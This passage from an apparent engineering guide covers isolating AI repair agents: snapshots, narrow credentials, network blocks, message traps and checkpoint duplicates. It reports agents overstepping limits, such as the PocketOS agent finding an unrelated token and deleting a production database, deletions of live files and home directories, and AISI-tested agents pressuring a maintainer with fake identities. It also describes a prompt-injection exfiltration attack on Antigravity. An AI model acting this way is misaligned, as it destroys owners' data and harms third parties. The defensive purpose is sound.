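The ratio is a rough guide because it counts tools, not how often the agent uses them or how much each use does. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent taking *n* steps will on average take at least (1 − ρ) × *n* steps that it cannot undo for free. That holds only if the agent uses the tools whose actions it cannot undo for free at least in proportion to their share of the toolbox. The agent might never use the texting tool, or it might send 4,000 texts with a single call.

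### What a snapshot saves

A filesystem snapshot records the files in a folder or on a disk at one moment, so that a program can put them all back later. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a sandbox that takes a snapshot before each risky command. It first sorts the command:

- Read-only commands, such as listing files, run immediately.
- Commands on a list of destructive ones, such as erasing the whole disk, never run.
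- For any other command, the sandbox copies the project folder, runs the command and checks its exit code, a number that is zero if the program reports success. After a failure the sandbox restores the copy, and after a success it deletes the copy.

The sandbox handled all 80 attempts correctly, 20 in each of four categories, including commands that failed partway. But Yan tested only ten scenarios, in one 250 MB Python project, with a 26-million-parameter model, which is very small for a coding agent. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but it is about 39% when calculated from those times.

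The sandbox is vulnerable because it uses the exit code to decide when to delete its snapshot. If the agent gets the reminder job past record 4,001 by deleting that record, the command exits successfully and the sandbox deletes the copy that still contained it. A safer sandbox keeps its snapshots until somebody has checked the patch.

A rollback should also preserve a record of what went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that rolling back in the storage systems ZFS and WAFL discards everything after the snapshot, including the evidence of the mistake. The paper's proposed filesystem logs each command's changes separately and keeps that log after a rollback.

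Snapshots can miss things even on the local disk. The rewind tool in *AgentRewind* (2026) doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions. If the agent's working folder is a Git repository, the tool restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history.

Better snapshots would fix such omissions, but they still could not take back information that has been sent, because a snapshot can only restore storage that its owner controls. When the reminder job sends a text, the information reaches the phone company, the customer's phone and then the customer, and restoring the booking service's disk changes none of them. As Yan puts it, a filesystem snapshot cannot "un-send" a web request. Restoring can even add to the harm if it clears the record of who has had a reminder.

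*Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote services, so one rollback can undo both a new file and a database update. This helps with data the company stores on those services, but not with what people have already read. Yan suggests pairing each outside request with a compensating one, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent started. That works for the server, at the price of a few minutes' rent, but a second message can only correct the first, which the recipient may already have read.

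An agent may also have no way to roll back its changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that carry memories, permissions or unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 of these works, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost.

The figure is rough. It combines reverting a stored fact, offsetting a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is rarer still. Two people labeled a sample separately and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The 435 works also include benchmarks, surveys and older research on human memory, which could hardly offer rollback. The survey covers agents with lasting memory, so it provides little evidence about coding sandboxes, where Git and disk snapshots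 already provide some protection.

### The reminder job's actions, sorted

Applying the five classes to the booking service shows how much depends on where the agent acts.

| Action | On the live system | In the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | R0 | R0, from an exported copy |
| Add two lines that skip a record without a phone number | R1, if the old version is saved and the job has not run since | R1 |
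| Fill the empty field with a made-up number | R1 until the job next runs, then R4, because a stranger gets the text | R1, because no text leaves |
| Rent a second server to finish the run faster | R2, because the company can cancel it and pay for the time used | Blocked, because no credential there can order one |
| Delete record 4,001 and its reservation | R3 if only an administrator can restore the backup, R4 if there is no backup | R1, because the customer is invented and a snapshot exists |
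| Rerun the job from the first customer | R4, because 4,000 people get a second text | R1, because no text leaves |

The made-up number is the easiest of these to misjudge. The edit changes one field, and the agent could restore the old value a minute later. The harm comes from the ordinary nightly run, which nobody would think of as part of the repair. To tell whether an action on a live system can be undone, somebody has to know every scheduled job and automatic notice that will use its result. Those jobs can run in a sandbox too, but there they only change files that a snapshot can restore.

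## Keeping the agent away from production

Enforcing the first ban requires finding and closing every path from the sandbox into production. This takes eight steps, most of them ordinary security practice. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026, mentioned earlier, is a useful test case for them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, and searched for a token that would let it do so.

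The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to Railway. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. As far as Crane could see, its backups were gone too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

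Reports differ on what the agent was doing. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), it was optimizing infrastructure with a key PocketOS had given it, and misread a command to clean up unused resources. None of this is in Crane's post. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane blames Cursor and Railway for nearly everything and his own company for very little, but his sequence of events matches Railway's.

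The recovery is also easy to misreport, because Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway restored the data. PocketOS then had only the old backup, which fits the report in Techzine, a technology news site, that it could not fully recover the last few months of data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) more cautiously reports that the data was recovered "apparently in full".

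Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Live Science warns that such text is a product of training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Examining the token is a better way to find the cause.

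### 1. List every route to production

It is best to start with the live systems and list everything that lets a program read or change each one. The booking service's list would include the database password, the login to the server that runs the reminder job, the cloud provider's API, and the key to the texting account.

Keeping an agent away from production may also require limiting its access to the code repository. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a switch that determines whether the next push to a chosen branch triggers a deployment. With that switch on, an agent that can push to the branch can change production without a production password.

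The list should record what each credential can do, regardless of its label. PocketOS knew it had a token for managing domains, and someone listing credentials by purpose would have judged that token harmless.

### 2. Remove the credentials

A developer's computer is a poor starting point for a sandbox because keys collect in its settings files, saved logins, command history, and environment variables (values the operating system passes to each program). It is safer to start with an empty machine and copy in only what the repair needs.

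Deleting a key from a code repository doesn't remove it from Git's older commits, so the owner must also revoke the key at the service that issued it. Scanning programs can find keys that follow a known pattern, but they may miss an ordinary password.

This step would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The agent might still have decided to delete the volume, but Railway would have refused a request without a valid token.

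A company should also remove leftover credentials before it narrows the agent's own. An agent with narrow credentials is refused access more often, and a refusal can lead it to look for another key. The PocketOS agent began its search after a credential mismatch, and the small models tested by Kaya and colleagues mostly came across the planted administrator password after the database had denied them access. If a company restricts the agent's key but leaves an old, powerful one in a forgotten file, it may make the agent more likely to use the old key.

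### 3. Issue separate, narrow, short-lived credentials

A repair agent may still need a few credentials, for example to log in to a test database. It should have its own credentials, so that the logs show which actions were the agent's and the owner can revoke its access without locking out anyone else.

Abdelwahab lists four levels of access to Railway's API:

- An account token works on everything in the account, across all its workspaces.
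- A workspace token works on one workspace.
- A project token works on one project, and the owner can narrow it to one environment, such as staging.
- OAuth, a standard for letting one application act for a user of another, gives an outside application only the permissions that the user has granted.

PocketOS had an account token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have been enough, because Abdelwahab describes project tokens as restricting where the holder can act but not what it can do there. A token for managing production's domains could apparently still have deleted production's volumes.

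Databases usually allow finer limits. *PocketOS got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete*, a post on a forum for small software businesses, describes one firm's response to the incident. The firm gave its cleanup agent a database login that cannot read the tables of users and orders. During a normal cleanup, the agent tried to read them, and the log recorded the denial. The firm also moved its tokens into a vault, a program that stores secrets and hands them out on request. The vault gives the agent a token at the start of each task, and the token expires when the task ends. Setting up the vault took about an afternoon.

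Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that no agent can complete by itself. This would work if the confirmation reached a person through a separate channel, such as a text to the owner's phone. A simple "are you sure?" prompt from the API probably would not work. One Hacker News commenter, who calls the problem "a privilege issue, not an execution issue", points out that the agent would have answered yes, or looked up the second request and sent that too.

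### 4. Use separate accounts, not just separate names

"Staging" is often only a label within the account that also contains production. SaaStr, for example, discovered that its development and live apps shared a database. Giving the sandbox its own cloud account, with a separate owner login and no permissions in the production account, makes many mistakes harmless. A token created there with far too many permissions works only within the sandbox account, and an agent that confuses two volumes can only confuse one test volume with another.

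A separate account alone would not have saved PocketOS, because a token from the production account works wherever the agent runs. A separate account protects against new credentials that are too broad, but only step 2 deals with existing ones.

### 5. Block network routes by default

The sandbox should start with no network access, and its owner should allow connections only to the destinations the repair needs, such as an internal copy of the usual software packages. The production database should likewise accept connections only from production machines, so that a leaked password cannot be used from anywhere else.

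The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with an ordinary web request to Railway's public address. If the network had blocked that address, the token would have been useless. But a team that manages its staging systems through Railway would have been tempted to approve the address, and the same address takes orders for production. A firewall can see where an encrypted request is going but not which volume it names. The repair agent should therefore run its test copy inside the sandbox, where it has no need to contact the hosting company. (An approved address may also carry messages out, which is a separate problem.)

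### 6. Limit the file system

In September 2026 a developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make eleven repairs to software that analyzes historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that he told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a mirror, a test copy of the project.

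The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another folder on the computer. These led to the live files. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear out the old one. That script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the mirror and 48,218 from the developer's live work.

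The agent's script contained a safeguard, but reports differ on why it failed. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, explains that the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link. TechRadar says the script's check protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders beneath them. In both accounts, the live files' only protection was a check the agent had written. The whole story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so the exact mechanism may never be known.

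A folder's name can mislead even without links. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes a case in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. Because `~` is also shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds personal files, the agent's later command to delete the folder targeted the home directory instead. Similarly, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says that GPT-5.6 sometimes tries to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location to make a temporary folder, and then deletes the real home directory by mistake.

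The sandbox should contain a full copy of the files, with no links or shared folders that lead back to the originals, and the agent should run under a user account that has no rights to the originals. If the agent then follows a path to the originals by mistake, it gets an error message. The agent's read access should also be limited, since the PocketOS agent did its damage with a token it had read from a file. Whether such a limit would have stopped it depends on whether that file was inside the folder the agent needed for its task.

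### 7. Store backups beyond the agent's reach

Crane says that Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery suggests that Abdelwahab is right that copies survived. But for more than a day PocketOS could not see them or find out whether they existed, so they were of little help to the rental companies on Saturday morning.

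A company therefore needs at least one backup under its own control, in a separate account whose credentials the agent never has. Production should be able to add new backups there but not delete old ones. Someone should also practice restoring them. A nightly backup of this kind would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but the company would have lost a day of bookings instead of three months and could have started restoring at once.

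A delay before deletion also helps. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, but its API erased volumes immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API, but that is a short time for unattended work. For PocketOS, the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, too early for a company that checks its alerts only on Monday to stop the deletion.

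Git's history is not a backup if it is stored in the folder the agent is working on. In the 48,000-file case, the script deleted Git's stored contents along with everything else. The surviving index listed 7,221 file paths but held no contents to restore. The developer admitted that he had not been properly using GitHub, where a second copy could have survived.

### 8. Try to break out

Finally, somebody should attempt a few forbidden actions from inside the sandbox, with the agent's own user account and tools:

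1. Use every credential in the sandbox to ask for something harmless from production, such as a list of its volumes.
2. Open a connection to the production database's address without logging in.
3. Create an empty file outside the sandbox and try to delete it from inside, first by its full path and then through a link.

All of these should fail. The tester should then repeat them from a machine that has access, where they should succeed, to rule out failures caused by a mistyped address. The tests need repeating whenever someone changes the sandbox. At PocketOS, the first test would have revealed the problem, since a token for managing domains would have returned a list of production volumes.

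When an agent tests a deletion safeguard, the target must be something disposable. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary folders, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, though an empty file would have tested the safeguard equally well. The safeguard correctly flagged the danger, but the test's own cleanup step used the same variable, which still held the location of the home directory, and deleted 700 GB. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

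### Containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

Steps 5 and 6 need an enforcement mechanism. The three common ones differ mainly in how much the agent still shares with the host, the computer it runs on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Method | What it isolates | What the agent still shares with the host | Cost |
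|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | One program and anything it starts, through rules that the kernel enforces | The kernel, the installed programs and often read access to many files | Very little, and it starts almost at once |
| Container | A separate set of files, processes and network connections | The kernel, and any host folder that somebody connects | An image of the software to build and keep up to date |
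| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The physical hardware, and any host folder that somebody connects | Memory and disk space for a second system, and usually a slower start |

Even just leaving the sandbox on and withholding full access seems to help. Sottiaux says that GPT-5.6's accidental deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox, although he is describing only a few reports. However, a user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reports that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac was emptied in September 2026 although full access was off. Nobody appears to have established the cause.

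Many operating-system sandboxes restrict writing much more tightly than reading, so they protect files from changes but leave forgotten access tokens readable. A container avoids this problem if it starts with only the project's files. But it shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. Access to the service that manages the containers is also dangerous, because the agent could use it to start a new container with the host's whole disk attached.

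A virtual machine has the strongest boundary of the three, but shared folders weaken it as well. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes an unconfirmed case in which an agent ran a delete command inside WSL2, the Windows feature that runs Linux in a lightweight virtual machine. The command wiped the Linux system and then continued to the Windows drives C: and D:. It could reach them without breaking out of the virtual machine because WSL2 makes them available as folders inside Linux.

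For unattended repair, a virtual machine without shared folders is probably worth the extra overhead, since the agent will run code that nobody has read. But no type of isolation makes up for a credential left in the sandbox by mistake. With the domain token and an open network, the PocketOS agent could have sent the same request from inside any of the three.

### What isolation costs

Isolating an agent has drawbacks. The agent cannot inspect the live system during a fault, and somebody has to build and maintain its test environment. Approvals also take time. At the small firm that restricted its cleanup agent, a person must approve every deletion and clears the queue twice a day. According to the post, this works at the firm's size but would be too slow for a company like PocketOS.

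Better tools can reduce some of these drawbacks. Cooper told Latent Space, a podcast for software engineers, that Railway wants to make it trivial to clone a whole environment, including production data, so that people can try changes on the clone and merge them back. An agent with a faithful clone loses much less by staying out of production. The clone needs cleaning first, though, because it may include production's keys, and the booking service's clone would contain 12,000 real phone numbers.

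The PocketOS agent's staging task did not include deleting a production volume, and the options developer had already told his agent to leave the original files alone. In both cases, working isolation would have blocked only actions nobody wanted, and the agent could still have attempted every part of its assigned job.

The objection is stronger for faults that appear only on the live system, for instance under heavy traffic or with one customer's unusual data. An isolated agent may fail to reproduce these, and then a person has to investigate or export more evidence. The reminder job is an easier case because the sandbox can hold everything the agent needs to find out why the job stopped at record 4,001: the error log, the code and an invented customer without a phone number.

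## Keeping messages from leaving the sandbox

A sandbox that is cut off from production can still send messages to real people. To text a customer, a program needs only a phone number and a service that accepts the message. The number may be in an exported log or an old test file, and every developer may have the key to the texting service.

On the evening of 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent part of its mailing list an email with the subject line "Integration Test Email #1". Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* (2021) quotes the entire body: "This template is used by integration tests only." (An integration test checks that separate parts of a program work together.) About an hour later, the company apologized and blamed an intern, according to the Washington Examiner (2021). Its statement didn't explain how the test came to use real addresses.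 Some subscribers suspected the email was an advertisement for a new show (KSAT, 2021). The email did little harm because it had no real content, but restoring a backup could not have recalled a more harmful one.

### Senders that are easy to miss

The obvious source of outbound messages in the booking service is the line in the reminder job that requests a text. Most systems have other sources, some of which send messages as a side effect of another operation.

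| Sender | How it could reach somebody from the sandbox | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mail library | The job emails an administrator about each crash | A local mail server that delivers nothing |
| Text-message service | The job orders the reminders | A small program that accepts the same requests and writes them to a file |
| Payment service | A test booking triggers a charge, and the payment company emails a receipt | A stand-in that returns invented receipts |
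| Webhook | A changed booking notifies a partner's calendar | A local address that records each call |
| Scheduled job | A copied timetable sends last week's newsletter again | An empty timetable, with each job started on purpose |
| Database trigger (a rule that runs when data changes) | An edit to a customer's record queues a "your details have changed" text | The same rule, with a queue that empties into a file |
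| Alert | A crash in the sandbox wakes the engineer on duty | A log file |
| Issue comment | A comment on a code-hosting site emails everyone who follows the discussion | A text file with the proposed comment |
| Package publication | A build script uploads the new version to a public registry | A private registry inside the sandbox |

Even a single kind of sender may have several settings. *Sending email*, a page in the manual for the web framework Django, gives an example of a project with three mail configurations: a default, one for notifications and one for administrators. Redirecting only the default leaves the other two sending real email. Django also has a logging component that emails errors to a site's administrators, so a repair loop that runs overnight can send them an email each time it triggers an error.

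### Replace each sender with a trap

A trap accepts and records a message as the real service would, but doesn't deliver it. Mailpit, a small program that acts as a mail server, does this for email. People can read the captured messages on its web page, and other programs can check them through its API.

Some frameworks include their own mail traps. New Django projects print their email to the screen, and Django's test runner keeps it in memory, where the tests can examine it. But the test runner captures email only during tests, so if a repair agent runs the reminder job directly, the job uses whatever mail server its settings specify.

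The trap has to return a realistic answer. If the sandbox blocks the texting service instead, the reminder job fails at the first customer with a connection error and never reaches record 4,001. An agent trying to remove the error may then delete the step that sends the texts. The trap's address also belongs in a setting outside the files the agent can patch. Otherwise the patch may carry that address into production, and the next night's reminders would go to a trap that doesn't exist there.

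### Use test credentials outside the repair loop

A local stand-in is only as accurate as its author's knowledge of the real service. Many providers offer test modes that match the real service more closely. Twilio's *Test Credentials* describes keys for testing texts and calls without contacting real phones. Twilio validates each request as it would a live one, but charges nothing and changes nothing in the live account. Special phone numbers trigger specific errors, such as a full message queue or a recipient that can't receive texts. According to *Testing use cases*, from the payment company Stripe, test and live modes can't access each other's records, and card networks don't process payments made in a sandbox.

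But "test mode" means different things at different companies:

- The sandbox of Paddle, another payment company, does send real email. Since March 2024, according to Paddle (2024), it has sent customer emails only to addresses at the account owner's own domain, and has forwarded the rest to the owner.
- Piano's *Why don't I receive emails sent during testing in Sandbox?* explains that the subscription company generates the emails and displays them in the customer's record, but doesn't send them.
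- SendGrid, Twilio's email service, has a sandbox mode that the sender must switch on in each request, as Twilio's *Sandbox Mode* describes. A program that omits the setting sends a real email.
- Bird's *Test email delivery (mail sandbox)* describes a mode with no switch at all. Bird simulates delivery when the recipient's address is one of its special test addresses and otherwise sends the email.

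Test credentials also have a drawback for unattended repair, because a test request has to leave the sandbox to reach the provider. Twilio's test and live requests for sending a text go to the same web address, so a firewall that allows test requests also allows live ones. An attacker could hide a key to their own Twilio account in something the agent reads, along with instructions to text them the customer list.

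It is safer to let the agent work only with the local trap. A program outside the sandbox, which the agent can't control, can then submit the recorded requests with the test key and copy the responses back. This catches badly formed requests without giving the agent a way out of the sandbox.

### Replace real addresses in the test data

Message traps can fail, so the test data should contain no address or number that could reach a real person. An invented address may belong to somebody, so test addresses should use example.com, a domain reserved for examples. US phone numbers should come from the range 555-0100 to 555-0199, which is set aside for fictional use. With a service like Bird's, safe test data is the only safeguard, because any real address in the test list receives a real email.

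The invented contact details should preserve whatever in the real ones might have caused the fault. A missing phone number has to stay missing, and two customers who share a number should share the invented one. Contact details also appear outside the obvious columns, such as in customers' notes, log lines, and the setting that lists which administrators to email about errors.

### Block the network behind the traps

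A trap catches messages that a program sends through the sender the trap replaced. A coding agent can bypass the trap by writing a new script that contacts some other service, so the sandbox also needs a network block.

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents attempted cybersecurity challenges from inside virtual machines. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

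AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so no agent escaped its sandbox. Willison (2026) writes that this lack of network sandboxing surprised him more than anything else in the report. Configuring a program's mail settings to catch outgoing messages would have done little here, because the agent was using accounts it had created on public sites.

We can't estimate from the share of 10 in 122 how often a repair agent would do such things, because these agents had been given hacking tasks with the developers' cyber-misuse filters turned off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the intended solution didn't exist. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents not to misuse the internet or manipulate people. But many repair sandboxes have open internet access for much the same reason, so that the agent can install packages. AISI now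 requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default, which is a sensible policy for repair as well.

Two connections need particular care. The internal copy of the software packages should accept downloads but refuse uploads, or it becomes a way to publish. And the agent usually needs a model that runs on another company's computers. The program that talks to the model can run outside the sandbox and pass only commands in and results out, so that the code under repair has no connection of its own. (The model's provider still receives those results, which is another reason to use invented customers.)

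The block also helps find forgotten senders. If the firewall's log shows the reminder job trying to contact an unknown address at the end of every run, the list is probably missing a webhook.

### Inspect the trap after each run

An empty trap may mean that the program sent nothing, or that nobody connected the trap. It helps to send one known message before each run and confirm that it arrives. After the run, somebody, or a program outside the sandbox, should check four things:

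1. whether the number of messages matches what the job should have sent
2. whether anyone received the same message more than once
3. whether any recipient is missing from the list of invented customers
4. whether the text is right, including the name and the time of the booking

The record of captured messages has to remain after the run ends. Laradock's *Mailpit* documents a setup that keeps captured mail only in memory, so stopping the container erases it. Twilio doesn't keep test messages either. *Why aren't my test credentials working* explains that they get fake identifiers and don't appear in Twilio's logs. The trap should therefore save messages in a place that the agent can't edit and that restoring a snapshot doesn't affect.

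### What a trap cannot show

A trap shows what the program tried to send, but not whether the message would have arrived. MakerKit's *Mailpit for local development* recommends a real mail server for testing deliverability, the appearance of the final email, and the records that let a recipient's mail server verify the sender. Texts sent with Twilio's test credentials also produce no delivery reports. If the reminder job waits for a report before marking a customer as reminded, those credentials can't be used to test that step.

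Some email providers simulate what happens after an email is sent. AWS's *Sending test emails in Amazon SES with the simulator* lists addresses that produce a successful delivery, a rejected email, an out-of-office reply or a spam complaint. These tests go through Amazon's live email service, which charges for them as usual, so they should run outside the repair sandbox.

A local trap may also fail to reproduce rate limits, the caps on how many requests a service accepts in a given time. It may accept 12,000 texts in a few seconds, while the phone company would make the same job wait. A provider's test mode isn't always suitable for testing this. Stripe, for example, warns against running load tests in its test mode. SendGrid offers a separate domain for load tests, which accepts every message and immediately deletes it, according to Twilio's *Safely Test Your Sending Speed*.

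A provider's test mode may also leave a message's content or timing untested. SendGrid's sandbox mode doesn't check that a stored template has a subject and a body, so an empty template could pass. Piano's sandbox doesn't run scheduled tasks, so notices due a certain number of days before or after an event never appear there.

No test mode shows how people will react to a message. Amazon's simulator can produce the notice that follows a spam complaint, but it can't show whether a sixth identical reminder would make a customer complain or cancel.

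### Five reruns, 20,000 duplicates

Suppose the agent has the live texting key and the reminder job always starts from the top of the list. The original run texted 4,000 customers and crashed at record 4,001. The agent tries five repairs, none of which fixes the fault, and tests each by running the job again. Every rerun texts the same 4,000 people before it crashes at the same record:

5 reruns × 4,000 texts = 20,000 duplicates

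Each of those customers has now received six texts instead of one, and the other 8,000 have received none. A limit of three attempts, like the one in Just AI's healer, would still allow 12,000 duplicate texts.

The number of duplicate texts depends on how the job records its progress. If it marks each customer immediately after texting them and restarts from the first unmarked one, the five reruns send no duplicates. If it saves its position only after every 600 customers, the last saved position is 3,600, so each rerun repeats 400 texts, for a total of 2,000.

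A trap can expose this fault with very little data. Suppose there are ten invented customers and the fourth has no number. The original run and five reruns leave 18 messages in the trap for only three people. But if resetting the sandbox before each attempt also clears the trap, each attempt leaves three messages, one per person, and the job appears to send no duplicates. A trial needs to start where the real job stopped, with some customers already texted, and the trap needs to keep its record across all the attempts.

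### The same fault after a restored checkpoint

Rewinding an agent can also cause duplicate messages. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are records of the agent's state, so that the agent can resume from an earlier point after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint removes the agent's record of what it did after that point, including any messages it sent, so it may send them again.

Online services usually ask the sender to give each request a unique reference. If a second request arrives with the same reference, the service treats it as a retry and doesn't act on it again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this protection fails with agents. In their example, an agent generates a reference and transfers $500 to Bob, who controls another service that the agent uses. Bob makes that service return a malformed response, which crashes the agent. The framework then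 restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent pays again but generates a new reference, so the bank treats the second request as a separate payment and Bob gets $1,000.

In a test using the coding tool Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank, all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 trials without one did. This is a small test of one model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on any unusual behavior. Language models rarely produce exactly the same output twice, and even with randomness turned off, hardware rounding differences can change the result.

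*ACRFence* also surveys user reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and finds problems of this type in all of them, including emails that CrewAI resent and repeated charges after retries in n8n. According to the paper, none of the 12 guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

Their proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and concentrating on details such as the amount and the recipient:

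- If the request has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and doesn't repeat the action.
- If the meaning differs, it blocks the request, shows the agent the log, and requires it to declare explicitly that it is starting a new branch of work.
- If the request reuses a single-use credential, such as a manager's approval for one deletion, it informs the agent before the call goes ahead.

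Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be fooled by an attacker. In the reminder job, if a parent and child share a phone number and have bookings at the same hour, ACRFence might treat the second reminder as a repeat of the first and suppress it.

An easier way to prevent duplicates of simple messages is to have ordinary code build each message's reference from the customer's number in the database and the date of the booking. The reference will then be the same after a restore, so a service that checks references can reject the duplicate. The agent must not be able to choose the reference itself.

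Changing the order of operations doesn't solve the problem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that an agent that pays before saving its state may pay twice, while one that saves first may skip the payment. The same is true of the reminder job. If it texts a customer before marking the record, a crash between the two steps causes a duplicate text. If it marks the record first, the customer may get no reminder.

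Another approach is to delay the messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Cordon, which holds outgoing actions in a "staged outbox" until the whole task passes its checks. A trap is similar but never releases its messages, which suits repair trials because their messages are addressed to invented customers. If an agent restores a checkpoint in the sandbox and sends everything twice, the trap simply collects the duplicates.

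### How closed routes limit data theft

Closing these routes also makes data much harder to steal. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines the trifecta as three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The attacker can use prompt injection to choose what data the agent collects and where the agent sends it.

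A repair agent will often have the first two, because it needs the source code, which may be private, and the error log, which may contain text typed by customers. A company can reduce both, for example by removing notes from the log, but an agent with no code and no evidence can't repair anything. Outside communication is the easiest of the three to remove, because a repair trial with good traps doesn't need it.

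Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity coding tool. A web page with instructions in tiny type could manipulate Gemini, the tool's model, into collecting credentials and code from the user's workspace, which the tool's browser then sent to a malicious site. In a sandbox with no outbound network access, the agent could still have read the instructions and collected the credentials, but it couldn't have sent them out.

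Products that claim to detect such attacks are a weaker defense. Willison considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* says the permission settings built into coding agents don't remove the danger either, and recommends a separate sandbox with controlled network access.

Data can still leave the sandbox in the description of a patch. Willison notes that even a link for a user to click can carry stolen information, because the web address can contain it. An agent that has followed instructions in a malicious note could put such a link in the description, and a developer who clicked it would send the data from a computer outside the sandbox. An embedded image is worse because it may load without a click. The program that collects the patch should therefore treat the description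 as plain text and remove links and images before anyone opens it.

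## Confirming the fault and reproducing it in the sandbox

An agent without access to production can't observe failures there, so when the reminder job crashes, something else has to supply the evidence. The agent then has to determine whether the evidence points to a real fault and reproduce that fault in the sandbox. Otherwise it can't tell whether its patch fixes the fault.

### Exporting the evidence

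A small program on the production side can copy each error report into a folder that the sandbox may read but not change. The program accepts no requests from the sandbox. If the agent needs more evidence, it writes a request into its output file, next to any patch, and a person decides whether to supply it.

A useful report contains the error text, the stack trace (the list of function calls in progress at the moment of failure), the exact version of the code, the versions of the operating system and libraries, and how far the job had got. This detail seems to help repair agents. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an agent produced at least one valid patch for 43% of machine-reported bugs but only 17.9% of human-reported ones. Machines and people also report different kinds of bugs, so report quality may explain only part of the gap.

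The exporter has to remove secrets and personal data before the copy leaves production. It is safer to list the fields that may leave than to search for things that may not, because a search for phone numbers won't recognize a customer's name in the middle of a sentence. The exporter can replace each customer with a fixed code, such as "customer A", so that the agent can still see when one person got two texts. The list that matches codes to people stays in production. (None of this removes hostile instructions from the log, which are a separate problem.)

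### LangChain's pipeline

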